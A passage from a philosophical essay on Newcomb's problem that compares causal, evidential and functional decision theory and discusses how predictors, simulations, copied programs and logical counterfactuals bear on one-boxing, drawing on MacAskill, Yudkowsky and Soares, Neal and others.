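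The prediction can fail if the agent can tell that she is in a simulation. Pinching herself won't tell her, as Aaronson points out, because her simulated double will do the same. But a simplified simulation might leave out a detail, such as the grain of the wooden table. An agent who knows about this flaw can take one box when the grain is missing and both when she sees it. The predictor then fills the box, and the real participant leaves with $1,001,000. A near-perfect record with participants who look for such flaws is therefore good evidence that they can't find any, while a record with people who never thought to look is much weaker evidence.

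It is harder to infer from accuracy that the simulation contains the agent's whole deliberation. Aaronson makes this inference because the agent could base her choice on anything. In his example, an irritating memory of a summer-camp counsellor leads someone to count the letters in a few names and words. There are 27, which is odd, so he takes one box. Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably could predict everything else about the person. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes the same argument using the letters in a childhood friend's name.

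Readers of the blog post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. One added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a participant knew and accepted it. These objections are good because Aaronson's argument concerns someone who might use any memory to decide, while a track record covers only the people who have played, few of whom will have chosen by counting letters. Neal's argument is stronger because he argues that simulation is needed for very high accuracy, around 0.9999, and a predictor that accurate must be right about nearly all the participants who waver.

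In his replies, Aaronson allows that the predictor needs to reproduce only whatever might affect the choice. This is a reasonable minimum for the argument. Suppose the agent thinks of an unusual reason for two-boxing, and the simulation leaves out the part of her that produced it. If she knows about the omission, she can infer from having the thought that she isn't the simulation. Most of Lewis's replicas fall well short of this minimum. A prisoner doesn't wonder whether she is the other prisoner, so uncertainty about who she is gives her no reason to decline the thousand, however well their choices match.

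### Copying a person and copying a program

Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human being because, by the no-cloning theorem, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. The predictor would have to copy only coarser features of the brain, and nobody knows whether a person's thoughts depend only on those. Neal guesses that the predictor could create a conscious being much like the participant, but that some participants would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from their copies.

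A program running on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to copy, because engineers design these machines to store and duplicate their states exactly. If the program's surroundings are also digital, with no camera feed or other outside input, the predictor can copy both, run them on a faster machine, and learn the choice before the original makes it. In the Oxford philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett argues that predictors and simulations matter in practice mainly for AI systems, which are far more likely than people to have copies and to have source code that others can read.

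Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human. One difficulty is that two computers running the same program on the same inputs might contain two conscious beings or only one. CDT favours one box in both cases. If there are two beings, the calculation above applies. If there is one, its decision arguably causes the box to be both filled and taken, which would make one-boxing better by the full 999,000.

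Randomness can make a copy choose differently from the original. Many programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule calculates from a starting value called a seed, and a copy with the same seed will make the same choice. If the randomness comes from outside the program, such as a physical noise source, the copy has the same probabilities but may choose differently. Suppose the program takes one box with probability 0.7. A predictor that runs one copy and predicts the same choice will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Even a predictor that knows the probability can't do better than 70%. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

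Randomizing doesn't let the agent avoid the original problem, though. Aaronson imagines a predictor that works out the agent's probability p of taking one box and then fills the box with probability p. The agent's expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. It is less clear how the self-location argument would apply to such a predictor, because it may calculate p without producing any particular choice. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of their theory for this case but find it unpromising, because its advice is unintuitive and doesn't match the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

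A predictor could also run several copies and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which every version of the agent independently takes one box with probability p. A simulated choice now matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The agent has a one-in-four chance of being real, so the advantage of one-boxing is

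−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, which is also the policy with the highest expected payoff. It beats always taking one box by eight cents.

The formula also gives a less welcome result at p = 0, where the advantage is −250. An agent who is sure that all her other versions will take both boxes can't change the majority on her own, so under CDT she should take both boxes too. The real agent then ends up with $1,000.

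Cooper and colleagues prove a general result that is consistent with this. It covers any predictor that behaves as if it sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and applied a rule to the results. If the agent counts worlds with more copies of herself as proportionally more likely, CDT always permits the best policy she could have committed to in advance, but it may also permit bad ones. In one of their examples, a more complicated prisoner's dilemma between twins, CDT permits always defecting, cooperating about 88% of the time and cooperating about 36% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst.

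### Prediction without a copy

The self-location argument gives an agent no reason to one-box under CDT when the predictor reads her without running anything like her. Consider a program with an explicit instruction to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor can find that line in the code and fill the box without running the program. For a more complicated program, the predictor might prove from the code which choice will follow, or measure the program's internal state and apply a formula fitted to earlier cases. None of these methods simulates an agent deliberating, so an agent who is deliberating knows that she is the real one, even if the predictor is always right and relies on the process that will produce her choice.

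Neal's 2006 paper says that anyone who believes in such accurate prediction without simulation or backward causation should at least hint at how it could work. That is a fair demand when the agent is human, but a predictor can work out what a simple program will choose by reading its code.

Barnett takes Lewis's replica to show that predictors and simulations are equivalent, so a decision theory should treat both as relevant or neither. The self-location argument can't justify treating them alike, because it works only if the agent might be what the predictor runs. It also lets her influence either the prediction or the real choice, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real agent, but never both. Under FDT, subjunctive dependence lets a single decision influence both, even if she is certain which one she is.

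## When a prediction depends on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly certain that the other shows 7336 too, because both displays depend on what the sum equals. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

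The two calculators would give the same answer even without a common cause such as their shared history on Earth. A calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also get the right answer. The colours of two pink calculators, however, are merely correlated, because if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causation also counts as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator's display had been different, a scribe copying it down would have written something else.

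A prediction can depend on an agent's decision procedure even if the predictor doesn't run her code. The predictor might use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, compares this to predicting what a calculator will show for 34 + 42. Anyone who knows that the calculator adds can do the sum herself and predict 76, though her method has little in common with the calculator's except the function they compute. Similarly, a predictor can read a program's source code and work out its choice without running it. The self-location argument gives the program no reason to one-box in that case, but FDT treats this predictor much like one that runs a simulation.

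Few predictors would model an agent perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that errors leave the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated", just as one calculator's display is good evidence about the other's even though a cosmic ray might have struck either. Even a slight dependence can make one-boxing the better choice under FDT. Suppose the predictor's model of the agent is accurate one time in ten, and otherwise the predictor tosses a coin. The chance of a full box is then 0.55 if the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing and 0.45 if it outputs two-boxing. The expected value is 550,000 for one-boxing and 451,000 for two-boxing.

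### What changes and what stays fixed

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write CDT and FDT in almost the same form. Each theory values an option a by adding up its value u in every possible state s of the world, weighted by a probability:

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(output = a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. Under CDT, the agent sets her physical act. The prediction isn't downstream of the act, so the probability of a full box stays the same and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision function. Her act and the prediction are both downstream of that output, so they change together. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing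 is worth an expected $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

An agent who knows that she follows FDT can be 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still leave the extra $1,000, because when she considers two-boxing, she imagines her decision function giving a different output, and in that scenario the box is probably empty.

Schwarz objects to describing this scenario as what *would* happen if she took both boxes. In ordinary English, someone who takes a box that is already full gets a full box. He recommends saying openly that FDT evaluates a different supposition, about what the theory outputs. This correction seems fair, and it clarifies the disagreement with CDT. A causal decision theorist can agree about what follows from each supposition but deny that the one about outputs should guide the choice.

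Another of Soares and Levinstein's examples combines a predictor with a mere correlation. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will pay it $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will refuse to pay. The homeowner then receives the letter.

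Under EDT she pays, because paying is excellent evidence that the house is sound. Under FDT she refuses, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites. Suppose the predictor never errs and 1 house in 100 has termites. People who would pay lose $10,990 on average (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000), and people who would refuse lose $10,000. CDT also recommends refusing.

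### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky and Soares use binding commitments to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, and the same method offers a rough test for other predictors. The agent imagines binding herself to an act before the predictor collects its information, and asks whether this would change the thing she cares about. With a 99% accurate predictor, a contract to one-box would raise a two-boxer's chance of finding the million from 1% to 99%. Even a causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 for that contract, but she would pay nothing for a contract not to smoke, because it would not change her risk of cancer.

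*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor that bases its predictions on whether people are Scottish or English. It fails this test because an Englishwoman who signs a contract to one-box is still English. Her opaque box therefore stays empty, and the contract costs her the $1,000 in the other box.

Suppose the predictor also checks a public register of one-boxing contracts and fills the box for anyone listed there. The same woman signs, and her box is full. This predictor passes the test, but it knows no more about how she reasons. It has found a new correlate, which she can produce at will. If the contract is enforceable, she has no decision left to make at the boxes. If it isn't, the predictor has already filled the box because she signed, and the register doesn't depend on what she decides now, so FDT and CDT each recommend taking both boxes. Once enough signers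 did that, the register would no longer predict their choices.

Passing the precommitment test shows that the agent could have influenced the forecast beforehand. The forecast depends on her decision procedure only if it would also change if her reasoning reached a different conclusion while her passport, her signature and everything else on record stayed the same. The test can't show this, because signing a contract gives the predictor new evidence.

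### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that most predictors would be more like the one that uses nationality than the one that models the agent. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A predictor can do better than chance by using the agent's nationality, her past acts or her favourite colour, and that is enough to create a Newcomb problem.
2. A predictor that uses these things neither runs the agent's algorithm nor represents it.
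3. When a predictor does neither, FDT treats its success as a mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes.
4. Most of the ways in which someone could predict the choice are like this.
5. So FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

In the colour example, the predictor paints the transparent box green because it knows that green is the agent's favourite and that she will struggle not to pick the box up.

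A predictor can be accurate without modelling the agent. Neal's two-category predictor, for example, reaches an accuracy of 0.770 without modelling anyone. Defenders of FDT sometimes write as if a good predictor must model the agent. Soares and Levinstein say that good predictors use the same decision procedures as the people they predict, or similar ones, and the August 2025 post explains the predictor's reliability in the same way. This is plausible for a predictor that is almost never wrong, even about people who waver. But the usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives only a track record, so the claim that the predictor models the agent is an extra assumption. Requiring only that the predictor use a *similar* algorithm doesn't help much either, because, as MacAskill notes, a predictor that goes by nationality doesn't use one.

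However, the example about Scots overstates how much FDT differs from other decision theories. A commenter on the critique points out that EDT also recommends two-boxing to an agent who knows her category and how the predictor treats it. EDT and FDT can disagree here only if she lacks some of this information, and people generally know their own nationality.

### Accepting two-boxing

The simplest reply is that FDT can accept that an agent should take both boxes when the predictor uses such methods. MacAskill credits this reply to Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT and commented on a draft of the critique.

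In his longer comments, Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about the money, from functional ones, where the money depends on her decision function. The standard problem is both if the predictor models her. If she can see into both boxes, it is only functional, because her choice gives her no new evidence about the contents. If the predictor uses a category and she doesn't know which one she is in, it is only evidential. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where FDT originated, advised one-boxing if the predictor uses features you can control by deciding to one-box, and two-boxing if it uses features you can't.

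Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to accept this. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because an agent can get the high payout just by predictably taking one box. That isn't true when the predictor predicts from nationality, because an Englishwoman known for one-boxing could still find the opaque box empty.

MacAskill repeats his earlier complaint in reply: the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its prediction, so FDT would lose much of its motivation. He has a point, since the usual argument for one-boxing relies only on the predictor's track record.

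Accepting two-boxing also weakens the argument that followers of FDT end up richer. In Neal's two-category example, one-boxers win $770,000 on average. If some followers of FDT didn't know their category and were split between the two in the same proportions as everyone else, they would take both boxes and win about $312,000 on average. To explain the gap, they would have to say that most one-boxers were lucky to be in the category with full boxes. Causal decision theorists say much the same about one-boxers in the standard problem.

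The *intuition* for one-boxing may depend on the predictor's method. The standard stories involve a brain scanner or a superhuman mind, and people who find one-boxing obvious may be reacting to the idea that something has read their thoughts. Several commenters on the critique thought two-boxing was plainly right when the predictor goes by nationality, though many of them were already sympathetic to FDT. Demski, however, agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like, and hoped that a better account of what depends on a decision would eventually fix this.

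### Past choices and other traits

Accepting two-boxing in all three of MacAskill's examples may concede too much, because past acts are different from nationality. Suppose the agent has played the game before and the predictor looks up what she did. The predictor has no model of her, but her earlier choice was an output of her decision procedure, so the record would have been different if the procedure had produced a different choice. Her nationality doesn't depend on her decision procedure in this way. A Scottish childhood may have shaped how she reasons, but reasoning differently now wouldn't give her a different childhood. The precommitment test also separates the two cases, since binding herself to one-box before her first game would have changed her record but not her nationality.

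This reply would extend the case for one-boxing to many realistic predictors, because people often predict each other from past behaviour. But an agent's past behaviour reflects the procedure she used at the time. If she has since studied decision theory and changed her mind, it may be weak evidence of the procedure she uses now.

Even if she reasons exactly as before, today's problem differs slightly from the earlier one because she is older and may remember how the last game went. Under FDT, she imagines a different output for today's problem, which requires some way to determine whether the earlier output changes too. Schwarz raises this as a general difficulty. If the two outputs change together, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of making a different choice in a different problem. If they don't, the record stays fixed and she should take both boxes.

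Two cases from Soares and Levinstein show why it matters what a trait consists in. In the first, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. She would like a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live with them than die. Soares and Levinstein prefer to define a psychopath by what someone would do in various circumstances. On that reading, the trait depends on her decision procedure, so under FDT she should not press the button.

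In the second case, the agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and always hit. Two thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so the value of shooting is about −16.7 in a simple EDT calculation.

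Soares and Levinstein point out that the lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs for a given input, so it must affect the agent's behaviour in some other way. In the version they work through, some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT advises, and the lesion affects which they do. Among people who do follow the advice, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%. For them, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. They acknowledge that filling in the details differently could change the answer, and that the psychopath case could be modelled like the lesion.

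The green box case seems closer to the lesion case. If the colour makes the agent grab the box without thinking, no decision theory can help her. If she deliberates, her conclusion can't change her favourite colour, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

Demski suggests that even a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent is a Scot who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, the other readers might have one-boxed too. That would raise the share of one-boxers in Scotland by at most ten percentage points. A predictor that goes by what most Scots do would change its forecast only if Scots were already closely divided.

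### Supposing a different output

All these replies make claims about what would be different if a function had a different output. Philosophers call such claims "logical counterfactuals", and MacAskill complains that nobody has explained what they mean. If an agent's decision function outputs one-boxing for a given input, that is a mathematical fact, so when she considers two-boxing, she is supposing something impossible.

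MacAskill considers the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, this world would be radically unlike ours. It might have no atoms, and so no box with a million dollars in it. He regards FDT as a "promissory note" until someone offers a better way to evaluate such counterfactuals.

Schwarz makes a related point about mathematical proofs. Mathematicians often show that a claim is false by supposing that it is true and deriving a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT's suppositions worked this way, it would be true both that two-boxing leaves the opaque box empty and that it leaves the box full. He also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output she is supposing is wrong.

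Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on what, and they describe working out such diagrams from evidence as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether those claims are contradictory. But an agent who is certain that she follows FDT, and has worked out that it recommends one-boxing, has a harder task, because she must reason about an output she knows to be impossible.

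Demski points out that CDT also needs a diagram, so he thinks the two theories are in much the same position. That seems too generous to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has explained how to work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, and that no comparable account exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. But Demski suggests that a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers.

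Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't suppose something possible instead, such as that she is the kind of person who one-boxes. That supposition would be enough to distinguish the main predictors discussed here. If she were that kind of person, a predictor that had studied her reasoning would probably have noticed, while one that had only checked her nationality would not.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor models the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. Their objection isn't entirely convincing, because she could have used a different function when the predictor studied her, and the predictor would then have modelled that one instead.

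The more modest supposition is about her alone, however, so it may not extend to a twin or a distant copy that nobody made by studying her. FDT is supposed to cover those cases too, but Schwarz shows that this breadth can lead to strange advice. In his example, someone knows that having children would make her miserable. She values her own existence and has reason to believe that her father followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Supposing only that *she* is the kind of person who remains childless would not change her father's decision.

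Philosophers and bloggers are still arguing about these problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT from July 2026, leaves it to others to settle whether logical counterfactuals can be well defined, while *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sketches a version of the theory designed to avoid such difficulties. MacAskill also objects to where FDT draws the line between predictors and other processes, and questions whether there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. Even without a full theory, most people can agree that an accurate model of an agent depends on how she decides, while her nationality doesn't. The case is much less clear when a predictor has only a record of her past choices, because it depends on whether those choices would also have been different if she decided differently.

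## Predictors between the two extremes

Most real predictors would fall between a table of nationalities and a copy of the agent. A shrewd friend might go partly by the agent's face and partly by how she argued the last time the subject came up. A crude simulation might include her views on decision theory but leave out her mood. A follower of FDT has to decide whether forecasts like these depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that she can't do this sensibly, because any line between predictors and other processes would be arbitrary, and there may be no fact about where it belongs.

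### A process that slowly becomes a predictor

MacAskill starts with a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking case. S inclines people to take one box, and it also puts money in the opaque box by a mechanism that involves no prediction. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity, so it recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, another person looks at S, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that routing the same influence through a person should matter so much, and he asks what happens if that person only half understands what she is doing.

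The pseudonymous blogger Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, replies that this misreads the theory. Heighn argues that only subjunctive dependence counts, and that S does not depend on how the agent reasons, no matter who looks at it. This is right if the onlooker knows only that people with S tend to one-box, since she is then no different from a predictor with a table of nationalities. But if she works out how someone with S would think about the boxes, she has a model of the agent, and FDT recommends one-boxing because of that model.

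MacAskill's other version of the case is harder to answer. In it, S itself becomes more elaborate, one small physical change at a time, until it is a full predictor that models the agent, and nobody looks at S at any stage. At some point FDT has to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. MacAskill thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change to S could affect which choice is right.

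### Accuracy and dependence

A toy model helps here, though no real predictor need work this way. Suppose that with probability d the prediction copies the output of the agent's decision procedure. Otherwise it comes from a correlate, which is right with probability r whichever choice she makes. Then

accuracy = d + (1 − d) × r

Under FDT, the agent supposes that her procedure outputs one choice and then the other, and she leaves the correlate as it is. Let c be her probability that the correlate points to one-boxing. The chance of a full box is d + (1 − d)c if her procedure outputs one-boxing and (1 − d)c if it outputs two-boxing. The difference is just d, so the advantage of one-boxing under FDT is

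1,000,000 × d − 1,000

Neither r nor c appears in this. Three predictors that are all right 90% of the time can therefore get very different treatment:

| Advantage of one-boxing | d = 0, r = 0.9 | d = 0.4, r = 0.833 | d = 0.8, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | −$1,000 | $399,000 | $799,000 |
| EDT, if she doesn't know which way the correlate points | $799,000 | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| EDT, if she does know | −$1,000 | $399,000 | $799,000 |
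| CDT, if she is sure she isn't a simulation | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

An evidentialist who knows nothing about her own traits needs only the predictor's accuracy for her calculation. Once she knows which choice the correlate indicates, her actual choice gives her no further evidence about the part of the forecast based on that correlate, and her calculation becomes the same as under FDT. So in this model FDT and EDT disagree only because of what the agent doesn't know about herself.

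A predictor's track record alone doesn't determine d. Solving the accuracy formula gives d = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r). If the correlate is right at least half the time, a predictor with 90% accuracy could have any d from 0 to 0.8. Observing more predictions would help estimate its accuracy more precisely but would leave d just as uncertain. At 99% accuracy, the range is even wider, from 0 to 0.98.

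If a predictor's accuracy is known, an upper limit on r gives a lower limit on d. For example, if no combination of traits could predict people's choices correctly more than 70% of the time, a 90% accurate predictor must have a d of at least 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Neal in effect relies on such a limit when he argues that only a simulation could be almost perfectly accurate.

### Does a sliding scale remove the jump?

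If d rises gradually as S becomes more like a predictor, so does the advantage of one-boxing. FDT's recommendation switches at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. On average, one-boxing earns the agent $100 less than two-boxing at d = 0.0009 and $100 more at d = 0.0011. A tiny change in S can therefore change which option is better, but only when the two are almost equally good.

Demski points out in his comments on the critique that any theory that compares expected values behaves like this. He adds that CDT does too when the agent is unsure about the causal structure. If the predictor cheats with probability k, by waiting until the agent has chosen and then filling the box to match, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is 1,000,000 × k − 1,000. CDT therefore also switches to one-boxing when k exceeds 0.001, and this is not generally considered a flaw in the theory.

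This seems a good answer if d changes gradually, but it might not. If a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, one small change to S might make S run it. Then d could jump from 0 to 0.8, raising the value of one-boxing by $800,000.

An agent who isn't sure what S does can treat d as a degree of belief, which can vary smoothly. An agent who knows every detail of S has no such uncertainty, so for her d would have to be something like a frequency. She could consider many ways her reasoning might have gone differently and count the share in which S would have changed its output to match. A crude S would respond only to large differences, such as a switch from EDT to CDT, while a more elaborate one would respond to subtler ones, so the share would tend to grow in small steps. But the share is well defined only if there is a fact about what S would have done, and critics of FDT doubt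 that there is.

The threshold is also very low. With the standard payoffs, FDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor's process follows the agent's reasoning only two times in a thousand. FDT may therefore recommend one-boxing more often than MacAskill supposes, since many human predictors pick up at least a little of how a person thinks. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.1, and far fewer predictors would reach it.

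### Which algorithm is it running?

MacAskill's second reason concerns what it means for two systems to run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours wouldn't and omits it wherever ours would, so it displays −5 for 2 + 3. If the sign means there what it means here, the calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, which is a different algorithm from ours. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours in another notation. The machine is physically the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm it runs beyond how we choose to read its display.

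He thinks the same is true of a simulation inside a predictor. Whether the simulation ran the agent's algorithm depends on how one reads its symbols, so whether FDT recommends one box or two depends on an arbitrary choice of reading. In his view, most philosophical accounts of computation don't help, because they only require some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and a single process can satisfy many mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and under FDT she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of boxes.

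The calculator example is less troubling for Newcomb's problem than it first appears, because a predictor's states have effects. One final state leads to a million dollars in the box and the other leads to an empty box, and relabelling the states doesn't change what is in the box. The agent wants to know whether the contents would have been different if she had reasoned differently, and she can ask this without deciding what the predictor's symbols mean. She still needs an account of "would have been different", which was the problem with logical counterfactuals.

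Computer scientists have a related dispute about when two programs implement the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation can capture this intuitive notion, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) replies that such disagreement is no reason to stop looking for a relation that captures the notion fairly well.

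FDT can avoid much of this dispute over how to distinguish algorithms that compute the same *function*. Yudkowsky and Soares count two calculators of different designs as computing the same function. This idea is precise for programs, which compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. But the condition is far too easy to meet when only one input matters. If today's Newcomb problem is the only input, a table with the entry "Scottish: one box" gives the same output as a Scottish one-boxer who has thought about it for an hour. The table differs usefully from a model of her only when her reasoning changes.

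Demski accepts that the indeterminacy is a big challenge, but he thinks other theories need an answer to it too, because whether an organism suffers seems to depend on which computations it performs. If so, there needs to be a fact about which computations those are, and a satisfactory account of that fact would not refer to the US economy. This argument gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to expect a solution, but it doesn't supply one, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that suffering depends on computation.

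### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in July 2026 by a writer with academic publications on decision theory, tries to do without a definition of sameness. Under this proposal, two processes are equivalent for an agent's purposes if she can construct the equivalence and use it. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and what she can expect from it. Then she searches the world for processes that match her own decision process. For each candidate, she finds the behaviour that would give the best result if the match were real, allowing for the chance that it isn't. If none of these is better than the CDT option, she follows CDT.

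A match here is a mapping φ that relabels inputs and outputs. If f is the agent's process and g is the other one, they match when

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs that matter. That is, relabelling the question and giving it to g produces the relabelled answer of f. For the two calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and flips the sign of each answer. The calculators match, and nobody has to say what the foreign minus sign "really" means. The mapping can also be partial. In a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of herself, all an agent needs to know is that both will cooperate or both will defect.

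The agent must also be able to exploit the mapping, which means understanding its inputs and outputs well enough to see how changing her own behaviour would change the world to her benefit. This requirement is meant to deal with MacAskill's example of the US economy. The author observes that nobody has proposed a plausible mapping of that kind between a brain and the economy, so an agent has nothing to act on. That seems fair as practical advice, but it sets the example aside because nobody could use such a mapping, without showing that none exists.

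If the agent has confidence q that a mapping to the predictor is real, the arithmetic is the same as in the model above, with q in place of d. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the mapping is real and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so its expected advantage is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000.

The author applies the proposal to several predictors:

| Predictor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time | Both boxes | Nobody has seen the gene change with the agent's decision |
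| Checks nationality | Both boxes | The agent's behaviour doesn't select her nationality |
| Shrewd human with a good gut sense | Usually both boxes | The connection is real but limited |
| Simulates the agent | One box | The simulation does what she does |
| Simulates an agent who can tell when she is in the simulation | One box if simulated, both if real | The predictor fills the box and she takes everything |

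As predictors and agents grow more sophisticated, the recommendation changes from taking two boxes to taking one and then, for the real agent, back to two. The author endorses these switches because they occur where a usable mapping appears or changes. He also says that if the Scots work out that the predictor goes by nationality, they should all take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 each. This would presumably work only until the predictor updated its figures.

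The proposal's recommendation for facing a shrewd human predictor is hard to reconcile with its arithmetic. The author says that the agent will usually two-box and that the human will correctly predict it, which leaves her with $1,000. But if she had even 1% confidence that the human's gut sense follows her decision, one-boxing would be worth $9,000 more. To justify two-boxing, she would need to believe that the human is relying almost entirely on her manner and reputation. The author may have that in mind, or he may be thinking of what a clever agent would like to get away with.

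The proposal leaves much to judgement, because it gives no rule for how confident the agent should be in a mapping. The author lists ordinary ways of finding one, such as recognising identical code on two machines, or feeding two processes a wide range of inputs and trying hard to make them disagree. He also recommends randomised trials of anyone who claims to be a predictor, to check that they aren't relying on something like the gene. He accepts that finding a mapping can be arbitrarily difficult in practice, and that two agents with different skill at it may reasonably make different choices. He also concedes that some predictors would defeat the theory, such as one that rewards an agent for choosing her second-best option.

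### The critics' case

A few days before the proposal appeared, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger with broadly causalist sympathies, argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT has no real content. He concentrates on near-copies. He asks whether, if one person's algorithm had a different output, his brother's would too, and he asks the same about a language model and a slightly newer version of it. He can make sense of being 80% confident that a similar person will cooperate if he does, but he denies that there is any further fact about how one algorithm would change if the other did.

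FDT's defenders might rely only on the agent's confidence, by having her imagine learning that her algorithm one-boxes and ask how much money she should then expect. Bentham's Bulldog shows that this gives the wrong result when the predictor goes by a gene. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes is good evidence that she has the favourable gene, so she would take one box, which FDT is supposed to reject. Counting only the effects on other algorithms doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it. Its output is correlated with the agent's decision to smoke, even though smoking is still harmless.

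Pragmatic FDT handles the lesion-checking algorithm because it requires evidence that the other process changes when the agent's decision does. Its treatment of near-copies is less secure. If someone tests two processes on thousands of inputs and finds no disagreement, Bentham's Bulldog could say that she has found only a very strong correlation. A defender would have to reply that a correlation which survives deliberate attempts to break it is worth more than one observed in passing. Scientists routinely reason this way about causes, but they have a clear idea of what changing the cause would involve.

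His other complaint concerns equally good predictors. Suppose a gene test and a simulation have given the same forecast for every participant so far, mistakes included. FDT apparently recommends taking two boxes with the gene test and one with the simulation, and he thinks it absurd that the kind of predictor should matter. A follower of FDT can answer that the forecasts agree about people as they are, but would differ if someone reasoned differently and kept the same genes. She should also be suspicious of the example, because a simulation that goes wrong in exactly the cases where a gene test does is probably reproducing the effects of the gene and very little of the reasoning. In that case its d is close to zero, and FDT recommends taking both boxes with either predictor.

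He also describes a paradox in which an agent and her opponent are psychologically identical until they face a prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent defects. If the agent defects too, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, in which case she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, and she should have defected. The paradox arises because their choices determine whether the algorithms are the same. It doesn't arise if dependence is defined by what the opponent *would* do across many possible changes in the agent's reasoning, since a single pair of choices doesn't determine that.

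### Changing the procedure and watching the prediction

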